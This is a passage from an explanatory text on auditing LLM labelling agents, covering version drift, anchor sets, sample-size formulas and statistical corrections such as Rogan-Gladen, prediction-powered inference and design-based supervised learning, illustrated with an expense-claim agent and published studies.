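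People also change their behaviour in response to the agent. An employee whose claim was held up may explain the next expensive hotel more fully, which helps the agent label that claim correctly. Others may learn to make ineligible claims look ordinary. If that lowered sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70, the apparent rate would fall to 11.5%, and correcting it with the old error rates would give 7.6%. The company might conclude that its controls were deterring abuse, even though 10% of claims were still ineligible and the agent was missing more of them. Such adaptation is plausible, but measurements of it for language-model agents seem to be lacking.

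### What a new version changes

The best measurements of changes in the instrument come from essay marking. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average score shifted in every pair:

| Change of version | Shift in average score |
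|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Claude Sonnet became more lenient at one update and much stricter at the next, so a team could not have predicted the direction of the second change from the first. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen pupils' scores fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation even if their writing had not changed. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, though a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points either way.

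These were changes between named versions, which a user would normally know about. Early evidence of undisclosed changes came from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code very differently in June than in March, and OpenAI never disclosed when or how it updated the models.

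Model updates can also change the gap between groups. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) tested three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023 and early 2024, which rated how harmful various claims were while imitating men or women. One update cut the gap between simulated men and women on abortion claims from 2.09 points to 1.09. Someone tracking that gap would have concluded that opinions were converging. Ratings of control items such as "A circle is round" also shifted by up to about half a point.

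An update that improves overall accuracy can still mislabel cases that the old version labelled correctly. Suppose a new version of the expense agent stops wrongly flagging 3% of eligible claims but starts wrongly flagging another 1%. Wrong flags fall from 450 to 270, but 90 claims that the old version would have passed are now held up.

Knowing in advance which items an update will break would let a person check them. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in five updates to open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming tasks. On one set of 164 programming tasks, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each update broke between 10 and 17 of those.

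The new model's confidence in its answer was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions gave to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one. Labelling is closest to the multiple-choice questions, which suggests trying confidence first, but Sheng and Lu did not test labelling tasks. Most of the signals require access to a model's internal values, which companies that rent a closed model don't have.

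### One version, two results

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, points out that even when a customer requests a dated version of a model, the provider can still change the request grouping, numerical precision, safety filters or routing. *Auditing a Moving Target* calls this "version drift" and uses "product drift" for cases in which the provider withdraws the model or replaces it with another under the same name.

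*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) describes a possible example. An agent answered questions in one of 11 styles, such as step by step or with analogies. GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard one, and the agent then used winning styles more often and losing styles less often. Liu measured how much the habits learned on one kind of task carried over to another. On this measure, 0 means no carry-over, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

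In May 2026 the average over eight runs was 1.18, and no run was below 0.74. In June Liu repeated the experiment with the same protocol and the same dated version of GPT-4o, and all eight runs gave exactly 0. Liu concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it.

This is only one case, and other explanations are possible. Both batches reached GPT-4o through an intermediary. On 27 June, Liu requested the same version through a different service and again found a strong effect, between 0.99 and 1.25 in the main tests. If OpenAI had changed the model for everyone, the effect should have stayed absent unless the company had also reversed the change. The exact zeros are also odd because the agent picks styles at random, so usable verdicts from GPT-4o should have left at least small differences between runs. The intermediary may have supplied a different model in June, or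 returned verdicts that Liu's software could not read.

Whichever of these explanations is correct, a team that relied on those verdicts would have had a serious problem and could not have detected it from the version name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) provides weaker evidence of the same kind. In that paper, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent change in infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

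### Building an anchor set

An anchor set, which applies trend scoring to agents, is a fixed set of items with gold labels that the agent relabels at intervals. Since the items and gold labels stay the same, a change in the results beyond ordinary variation between runs must come from the agent. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set to determine whether a falling quality score means that a product has got worse or that the model judging it has changed.

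The company should save the original receipts and notes, the gold labels, and the version of the travel policy used to assign them. It should also record the model version, prompt, settings and output format, so it can tell which of these changed. If the agent looks up exchange rates, the anchor set should include the rates from the day of the claim, or the labels may change because the euro's value has changed. The agent should never receive anchor claims as examples in its prompt, because it would then do better on them than on new claims.

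Rerunning the set makes sense before adopting a new model, prompt or setting, and also on a schedule in case something changes unannounced. Sunkavalli had every model score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study. At the middle check, one model was no longer available.

Frequent checks need a statistical test that accounts for repetition. When nothing has changed, a test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, so a team that ran an independent test every week would get at least one false alarm in 93% of years. Li simulated a monitor that repeated such a test after every new anchor result, and it gave false alarms in 67–75% of streams where nothing had changed.

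Li's alternative treats monitoring as a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, which grows or shrinks with each anchor result. If nothing has changed, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the stake as often as it likes without increasing that chance. In Li's simulations, this method gave false alarms in about 3% of streams.

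Detection depends heavily on the size of the anchor set and the frequency of the checks. Li tested a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchor items and one check for every 20 live items, the monitor detected the switch in 4 of 60 simulated streams. With 200 anchor items and one check for every five live items, it detected the switch in all 60 streams on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 live items.

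### Comparing errors by class

Some published protocols compare kappa or the share of each label before and after a change. Both can stay the same while the agent's errors change substantially. In this table, every row has the same 10,000 claims, of which 10% are ineligible:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Apparent rate | Kappa | Rate corrected with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
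| Before any update | 0.90 | 0.95 | 13.5% | 0.74 | 10.0% |
| More wrong flags | 0.90 | 0.93 | 15.3% | 0.67 | 12.1% |
| More wrong flags and more misses | 0.72 | 0.93 | 13.5% | 0.56 | 10.0% |
| Fewer wrong flags, many more misses | 0.70 | 0.985 | 8.4% | 0.74 | 3.9% |

In the third row the share of flagged claims hasn't changed, so the corrected total is still right, but the agent now misses 280 ineligible claims instead of 100. In the last row kappa hasn't changed, but the corrected rate is less than half the true one. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal all of these changes.

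*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* proposes accepting an update if kappa changes by less than 0.05 and rejecting it if kappa changes by 0.10 or more. Under this rule, whether the drop in specificity to 0.93 passes depends on the share of ineligible claims in the anchor set. If that share is 10%, as in the pipeline, kappa falls by 0.06, which counts as a warning. If it is 50%, kappa falls by 0.02 and the update passes.

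The same protocol includes a log in which kappa falls from 0.68 to 0.65 after one change and to 0.52 after another, and an example about earnings calls in which it falls from 0.61 to 0.58 and then 0.53. These figures appear to be illustrations, since they come from a template and a sample design, and the protocol describes no study that produced them. In *OLAF*, a position paper without measurements, Imran and Zaman (2026) propose a similar routine with 50 to 100 items. Żatuchin tested for drift, but a later correction discloses that the test used a field that counted the word "Research" in each answer. Sunkavalli, Li, and Neumann and colleagues, by contrast, report measured shifts.

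### How many claims it takes

A set of 100 claims is too small to reliably detect the update's effect on the expense agent. If 90 of them are eligible, the update would raise the expected number of wrong flags from 4.5 to 6.3, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that 30 to 50 items are enough to detect a change of 0.05 in kappa for simple labels. But with 50 items split evenly between two categories, a single changed label moves kappa by 0.04.

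If the company draws a new sample of eligible claims in each period, the number it needs per period is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the false positive rates before and after the change. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a rise from 5% to 7%, the formula gives about 2,200 truly eligible claims in each period. To find that many, the auditors would have to review about 2,450 random claims, which at the earlier price of €20 each would cost €49,000 per period.

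Changes in sensitivity are even harder to detect when positives are rare. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 would require about 3,800 truly ineligible claims per period, nearly four years' worth, while detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would require about 200.

Rerunning the same claims can need far fewer, because claims that keep the same label cancel out of the comparison. Only the labels that change count, and the number of claims needed depends on how many changes go in each direction:

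| Effect of the update on eligible claims | Eligible claims needed |
|---|---|
| Breaks 2% of labels and repairs none | about 400 |
| Breaks 4% and repairs 2% | about 1,200 |
| Old and new errors are unrelated | about 2,200 |

False positives rise from 5% to 7% in every row. The saving disappears if the new version's errors are unrelated to the old one's, but two versions of a model usually share many mistakes. The company also pays for the gold labels only once. The claims should cover many receipt layouts, because errors cluster by layout. Running the old version twice before the update shows how many labels change between runs even when the model stays the same.

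Detecting a change can take fewer items with numerical scores than with yes-or-no labels, because a small change in strictness can move almost every score but changes a label only for items near the boundary. By rescoring 20 essays, Sunkavalli had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Agreement with human scores was less sensitive to these shifts than the average score, and it didn't show whether the model had become stricter or more lenient.

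### Receipts that the anchor set lacks

An anchor set cannot reveal errors on new kinds of item. Suppose a booking app introduces a new receipt design that appears in 500 of the year's 9,000 eligible claims, and the agent wrongly flags 40% of those 500. That adds about 175 wrong flags and lowers specificity to 0.93, as the update did. The anchor claims predate the new design, so the agent's results on them stay the same.

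Stable results on the anchor set therefore don't prove that the agent is unchanged. An update might affect only how the agent reads types of receipt that aren't in the set. The anchor results also won't change when employees start writing their claims differently. If the apparent rate rises while the anchor results stay the same, the company needs gold labels for recent claims to find out why.

Those recent claims can go into a new anchor set, but adding them to the old one would spoil the comparison with earlier results. The company can run the same version of the agent on both sets, then use the new set from that point on. If the travel policy has changed, someone must also check the gold labels against the new rules. Otherwise, an agent that applies the new hotel limit correctly will appear to have become less accurate.

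## Correcting totals and comparisons for known error rates

Anyone who knows the expense agent's sensitivity and specificity can work back from its apparent rate of 13.5% to the true rate of 10% without opening a receipt. Rogan and Gladen's correction for screening tests rearranges the identity that links the two rates:

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + J × prevalence

Subtracting the first term on the right and dividing by J gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

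prevalence = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / J

For the expense agent, this is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.10. With more than two categories, the analyst inverts the whole confusion matrix instead of dividing by one number.

A company has to estimate an agent's error rates from a calibration sample, a set of items with both agent and gold labels, and any error in those estimates carries over into the corrected total.

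### What 500 gold labels buy

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to language models that grade other models' answers. They give its variance as

variance = [A(1 − A)/n + (1 − P)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + P² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

where A is the apparent rate among the n claims that only the agent has labelled, P is the corrected rate, and Sp and Se are specificity and sensitivity. The calibration sample contains m₀ truly eligible claims and m₁ truly ineligible ones.

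Suppose the auditors label 500 of the 10,000 claims, chosen at random, and find 50 ineligible ones. If the agent's error rates in the sample match its true rates, the corrected rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7.5% to 12.5%. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from not knowing the specificity exactly. Having the agent label ten times as many claims would narrow the interval only from ±2.5 points to ±2.4.

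The calibration sample can contain any mix of eligible and ineligible claims, because the estimator uses only the error rate within each kind. An even split of 250 each would widen the interval to ±3.0 points, since the specificity estimate would rest on fewer claims. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each kind first and using the results to choose the split. For the expense agent, their rule gives about 410 eligible and 90 ineligible claims, which is no better than the random draw.

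The company could also ignore the agent and count the ineligible claims among the 500. That would give 10% ± 2.6 points, almost as precise as the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the estimator can beat a direct count from the same number of human labels only if J is above about 0.71, even at the most favourable prevalence of 50%. They tested seven models as judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

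### Small J and impossible answers

Dividing by J magnifies every uncertainty in the calculation. If the agent's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, J would be 0.20, and the same 500 gold labels would give an estimate of 10% ± 22 points. No correction is possible if J is 0, as it was for the coffee chatbot's release gate in the batch where it stopped nothing.

The corrected rate can also fall below 0 or above 1. It is negative when the apparent rate is lower than the estimated false positive rate, and above 1 when the apparent rate is higher than the estimated sensitivity. Suppose only 1% of claims are ineligible, so the agent flags 5.85% of all claims. If the agent's specificity is 0.95 but is estimated by chance at 0.93 from the calibration sample, the corrected rate is −1.4%.

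*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four models recommended films, toys and businesses that were not in the relevant catalogue. A language model decided whether each title was in the catalogue, and a person checked 201 of its decisions. For films, the raw rates of missing titles ranged from 0.6% to 2.7%, and three of the four became negative after correction.

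Ravikumar attributes the negative corrected rates to having only three labelled films that were truly missing from the catalogue. The published figures suggest a different cause, because they imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 films that were in the catalogue, an estimated error rate of 2.5%. Three of the four raw rates were below 2.5%, so that one label determined which corrected rates were negative. For toys, where about half the recommendations were missing from the catalogue, the correction gave plausible rates of 44.4% to 65.4%.

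Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero. That zero means the rate is too low to measure with this calibration sample, and some claims may still be ineligible.

### Adding back the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't divide by J. The analyst takes the agent's rate on the unlabelled claims and corrects it by the agent's average error on a random gold-labelled sample:

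estimate = agent's rate on the other claims + (true rate in the gold sample − agent's rate in the gold sample)

Suppose the agent flagged 70 of the 500 sampled claims as ineligible (14%), and the auditors found that 52 of the 500 were ineligible (10.4%). The agent's rate in the sample is 3.6 points too high. The agent flagged 13.5% of the other claims, so subtracting 3.6 points gives an estimated ineligibility rate of 9.9%.

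A tuned version, often called PPI++, starts from the gold sample and adjusts it:

estimate = true rate in the gold sample + λ × (agent's rate on the other claims − agent's rate in the gold sample)

The sampled claims contain slightly more flags than the others (14.0% against 13.5%), which suggests that the sample also contains slightly too many ineligible claims. The number λ sets how strongly to adjust for this. Setting λ to 0 ignores the agent's flags, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary formula. For the expense agent, the best value is about 0.62, which lowers the estimate from 10.4% to 10.4 − 0.62 × 0.5, or about 10.1%.

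The table shows how precise each method would be with 500 gold labels, 10% prevalence, and three agents of different quality. Each agent in the last two columns has equal sensitivity and specificity.

| 95% interval, in percentage points | Expense agent, J = 0.85 | J = 0.50 | J = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | ±2.6 | ±2.6 | ±2.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.5 | ±7.8 | ±22.0 |
| Prediction-powered, ordinary | ±2.1 | ±4.1 | ±4.9 |
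| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±1.8 | ±2.5 | ±2.6 |

With the expense agent's labels and the tuned method, 500 gold labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,060 would without the agent. As the agent gets worse, λ falls towards zero and the tuned estimate becomes a simple count of the gold labels, so a bad agent doesn't improve the estimate but does it little harm. The ordinary version and Rogan-Gladen don't reduce the agent's influence in this way, and with a weak agent both give worse estimates than the gold labels alone.

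Chen and colleagues prove the same ranking for large samples, with the tuned version having the lowest variance, followed by the ordinary version and then Rogan-Gladen. In their simulations with sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the tuned version. Rogan-Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased when only about 20 items had gold labels.

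They then used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random 10% of the human votes served as gold labels. The 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary prediction-powered intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and the tuned ones were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. In some comparisons, intervals from the judges' uncorrected labels never contained the true rate.

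The tuned method was clearly the best of these, but the judges' labels may have contributed nothing. Each calibration sample had only 41 to 49 human votes, and the standard formula gives an interval about 0.25 wide from those votes alone. The estimated J was between 0.14 and 0.46, far too low for the labels to help much.

### Last year's sample, this year's claims

Rogan-Gladen is less precise because it ignores the share of ineligible claims in the calibration sample. This becomes an advantage when that share is out of date. Suppose the company keeps last year's 500 gold labels, when 10% of claims were ineligible, and applies them to this year's claims. The agent's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but the true rate has:

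| | If the true rate is now 2% | If the true rate is now 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent rate | 6.7% | 22.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| Prediction-powered, ordinary | 3.2% | 18.5% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 5.8% | 15.3% |

The ordinary prediction-powered estimate subtracts last year's average error of 3.5 points, but the average error depends on prevalence. The tuned estimate, which was the most precise in the previous table, has the largest error of the three here because it starts from last year's rate.

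In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the true rate in the target data at 50% and varied it in the calibration data from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while the ordinary prediction-powered estimate was biased whenever the two rates differed.

Rogan-Gladen therefore requires the agent's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the calibration and target data. Prediction-powered inference requires the average error to be the same, which the company can ensure by drawing the gold sample at random from the claims it wants to count. A fresh random sample removes the bias in the table, but the auditors have to draw one for each new batch.

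The Rogan-Gladen correction still fails if the agent's error rates have changed. For example, using old rates after an update produced a wrong figure of 12.1%. A change in prevalence may also change the error rates.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes testing whether a calibration still works before relying on it. Landesberg and Narayan learned how a judge's scores relate to more expensive reference scores on one chatbot configuration's answers, then used that relationship to predict reference scores for other configurations. For each new configuration, they obtained a few reference scores and tested whether the average prediction error was zero. If it was not, they recalibrated or declined to report an absolute score.

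An experiment tested this calibration on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The calibration worked for a near-copy of the original configuration, a more expensive model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful version, overstating its quality by 0.31, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Intervals computed from the raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The reference scores came from GPT-5, so the experiment measures how well one model can stand in for another, not how well either agrees with people.

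A small test of this kind detects only large failures. With 100 gold-labelled claims, the company would know the expense agent's average error to within about 4.5 points. The update that lowered specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 changed the average error by only 1.8 points, so the test would usually miss it.

### Correcting a comparison

In the comparison of office and sales staff, 10% of claims in each group were truly ineligible, but the agent's labels showed 10.8% for office staff and 16.2% for sales staff. An analyst who corrects both figures with the overall sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 gets

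office staff: (0.108 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 6.8%

sales staff: (0.162 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 13.2%

The false gap has grown from 5.4 points to 6.4. When both groups share one set of error rates, the corrected gap is the apparent gap divided by J. This correction always makes a gap larger, and it can never remove a false gap or reverse a gap's direction.

Using each group's own error rates solves the problem:

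office staff: (0.108 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 10%

sales staff: (0.162 + 0.92 − 1) / 0.82 = 10%

But the company now has to estimate two sets of error rates from the same 500 gold labels. If it labels 250 claims from each group, and the samples match the true rates, the results are as follows:

| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.4 points | 4.1 to 6.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | 6.4 points | 4.6 to 8.1 |
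| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 0 | −5.0 to 5.0 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned, separate samples | 0 | −3.5 to 3.5 |
| Gold labels only | 0 | −5.3 to 5.3 |

The two incorrect results have the narrowest intervals. An analyst who judged the methods by precision alone would choose one of them.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the same failure with real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and other models judged whether the answers were right. Because the questions have an answer key, the true difference in accuracy is known. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points, where a positive number means that Gemma was more accurate:

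| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually better, but correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful, even with twice as many gold labels. The tuned method correctly ranked Gemma ahead, although its interval did not contain the true difference.

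Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group, with an interval for the difference between the two values, before applying shared error rates. That check would have exposed the problem in biology but not in maths, where the interval for the difference in J included zero (−0.25 to 0.02) and the shared correction still produced a significant difference between two practically equal models. Two groups' error rates may differ enough to matter even when a team cannot detect the difference, especially if the true gap between the groups is small.

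### A comparison that stayed undecided

Even a properly designed correction can leave the question unsettled. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examined whether pressure makes models more likely to invent facts. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. A follow-up message then either asked the model to reconsider or insisted that the subject was real and requested a direct answer. An automatic scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim.

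According to the scorer's labels, insisting raised the rate of unsupported claims by 11.3 points. Crayton estimated the scorer's error rates separately for the two messages, using 48 replies for each, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. The corrected increase was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, so the data were consistent with a large increase, no change or a large decrease.

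The calibration samples were too small. The scorer's specificity for the insistent message came from 28 replies, five of which it had wrongly flagged. If it had wrongly flagged four, the corrected increase would have been 5.6 points instead of 3.2.

Crayton also had a second labeller, Mistral Large 3, label the replies to both messages for all 300 pairs. By those labels the increase was 7.0 points (2.1 to 11.8), which settles the direction if the labels can be trusted. Mistral Large 3 is also a language model, so its labels are not strictly gold labels. With only 600 replies, labelling all of them was more useful than estimating error rates from a small sample and correcting for them.

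### Regressions with imperfect labels

Analysts often want to compare more than two groups or control for several factors at once. The company might ask how the chance of an ineligible claim depends on an employee's department, seniority and travel. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced design-based supervised learning for regressions in which the label is the outcome. It has four steps:

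1. The auditors label a random sample, and the analyst records each claim's chance of selection. If they choose 500 of the 10,000 claims with equal chances, this is 0.05.
2. The analyst splits the claims at random into, say, five groups. For each group, a statistical model learns to predict gold labels from the agent's label and other facts about the claim. It learns only from gold-labelled claims in the other four groups, so that no claim's own gold label influences its prediction.
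3. The analyst calculates an adjusted outcome for every claim. Without a gold label, this is just the prediction. With one, it is the prediction + (gold label − prediction) / chance of selection.
4. The analyst runs the regression on the adjusted outcomes in place of the labels.

The division in step 3 makes each gold-labelled claim stand in for the 19 similar claims that nobody checked, as well as for itself. Take the 1,350 claims that the agent flagged, of which two-thirds are truly ineligible. The table shows their adjusted outcomes when the prediction is right on average (0.667) and when it is much too high (0.90):

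| Flagged claims | Prediction of 0.667 | Prediction of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| No gold label | 0.667 | 0.90 |
| Gold label "ineligible" | 7.33 | 2.90 |
| Gold label "eligible" | −12.67 | −17.10 |
| Expected average over all flagged claims | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, even if the agent errs far more often on sales staff's claims. This is true because the sample is selected at random, and it requires no assumption about the agent's errors. For a simple total, the method is nearly the same as tuned prediction-powered inference.

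Auditors can sample some claims at higher rates than others, as long as the analyst knows each claim's chance of selection and none is zero. For example, they could label one in five flagged claims and one in 40 unflagged claims, or about 486 in all. This would estimate the total to within about 1.5 points, compared with 1.8 for 500 claims chosen with equal chances, because the agent is wrong much more often about flagged claims. But if the auditors never checked unflagged claims, they could not estimate how many ineligible claims the agent had missed.

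Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. For 17 of them, they estimated the share of texts in each category using labels from flan-ul2, an older open model, and 100 gold labels. Two of the tasks show what the gold labels did:

| | Misinformation | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| Average bias, model's labels alone | 9.0 points | 34.8 points |
| Average bias, corrected | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
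| Typical error, gold labels alone | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Typical error, corrected | 4.3 points | 4.9 points |

The correction removed the bias in both tasks, but its estimates were only slightly more accurate than those from the 100 gold labels alone, and with the weaker labels this benefit almost disappeared. On the remaining dataset, used for a regression about bills in the US Congress, the typical error was 14% lower than with gold labels alone. It was 31% lower when the model received five examples in its prompt and labelled more accurately.

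The method requires the whole collection of documents to be available when the auditors draw their sample, so a sample of last year's claims provides no guarantees about this year's. It also assumes the gold labels are correct. If the auditors are too strict with sales staff, the corrected regression will have the same bias.

### Twenty-one remedies compared

Baumann and colleagues ran the most extensive test of such corrections, having found that labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. They compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. The methods differed in how the researchers picked texts for people to label, which model labelled the rest, and how they combined the two sets of labels.

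The simplest way to combine human and model labels is to use human labels where they exist and the model's labels everywhere else. This helped little and still produced false findings in 30–38% of cases where there was no real difference, because the model's uncorrected labels usually outnumbered the human ones. Analysing just 100 human labels, without the model's labels, reduced false findings to about 10%.

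Statistical corrections also reduced false findings. Design-based supervised learning did so substantially, and confidence-driven inference, which concentrates human labelling on texts the model is likely to get wrong, brought the rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. The trade-off was that the rate of missed findings rose by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.

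Much of that loss was unavoidable. Baumann and colleagues counted a finding as missed if it appeared in the full set of human labels but not in the corrected analysis, and the full sets had about 3,900 texts on average. A sample of 100 has little chance of revealing a modest difference. If 15% of claims in one department and 5% in another are ineligible, an analyst with 50 perfect labels from each would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. Analyses of the uncorrected mixture miss fewer real differences partly because they report so many differences, real or not.

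With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%. On average, this was lower than with any method that used the models' labels, including the corrections. This is consistent with the proof that a well-tuned correction is at least as precise as gold labels alone, because the proof applies to large samples and the best choice of λ. Untuned corrections can add noise when the model's labels are weak, as the table of intervals showed. The 1,000 labels also covered up to 70% of some datasets, so the models' labels could add little information.

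Picking the model that did best on the human labels lowered the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o. How the researchers chose texts for human labelling made little difference. More accurate labels from newer models would make the corrections more useful. A tuned correction clearly helps with a labeller like the expense agent, which has a J of 0.85.

### A correct total with the same wrong labels

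All these methods correct totals, comparisons or regression coefficients, but leave the agent's labels unchanged. Egami and colleagues state that their method cannot classify individual items. An adjusted outcome of −12.67 is useful in an average but does not show how to classify an individual claim. Even after a perfect correction, the finance director can use the results to set a budget or report a trend, but not to decide which flagged claims to pay.

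If the company released 350 flagged claims at random to match the corrected total, it would have exactly the right number of flags, 1,000. But about 333 of them would still be on valid claims, and about 333 ineligible claims would have no flag.

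## Auditing a pipeline in operation

Once the expense agent is in use, employees appeal when it flags a valid claim, and clerks find more of these errors when they check flagged claims. But employees don't appeal when an ineligible claim is paid, so the records of appeals and checks contain almost none of the 100 ineligible claims that the agent missed. To find both kinds of error, the company needs people to review a random sample of live decisions, called an audit sample.

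### Why flagged cases mislead

If a clerk checks all 1,350 flagged claims and finds 900 ineligible, the company knows the agent's precision is 66.7%. Precision would be the same whether the agent had missed 10 ineligible claims or 5,000. An analyst who calculated sensitivity and specificity from the checked claims alone would get 100% and 0%, because the agent flagged all of them.

Appeals are even less informative, because they also depend on who complains. In the earlier comparison, the agent wrongly flagged 90 claims from office staff and 360 from sales staff. If office staff appeal half of their wrong flags and sales staff appeal a tenth of theirs, the company receives 45 appeals from office staff and 36 from sales staff.

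Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test result influences who gets the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
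| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. But five of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies about 50 cancers among all 400 patients with normal scans. Scaling up the counts for both normal and abnormal scans gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%. The scan therefore misses many cancers and raises few false alarms, although the biopsied patients alone suggested the opposite.

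The scaling assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy resemble those who did not. Appeals break that assumption because people with sound claims are more likely to appeal. The corrected sensitivity can also depend on one or two patients. It would be 77% if two of the 40 had cancer and 87% if only one did.

Verification bias was once common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 articles in major medical journals, in which 54% of the studies had this bias.

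### When the decision hides the truth

Auditors can reread a receipt whatever the company did with the claim, but some decisions prevent anyone from finding out whether the label was correct. If an agent labels a job applicant unsuitable and the employer rejects the application, nobody learns how well the applicant would have done the job. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem with bail. A court can see whether a released defendant failed to appear for trial, but not whether a detained defendant would have done so.

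D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions people hope to improve. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Sampling more rejected applicants doesn't help, because the missing outcomes never happened.

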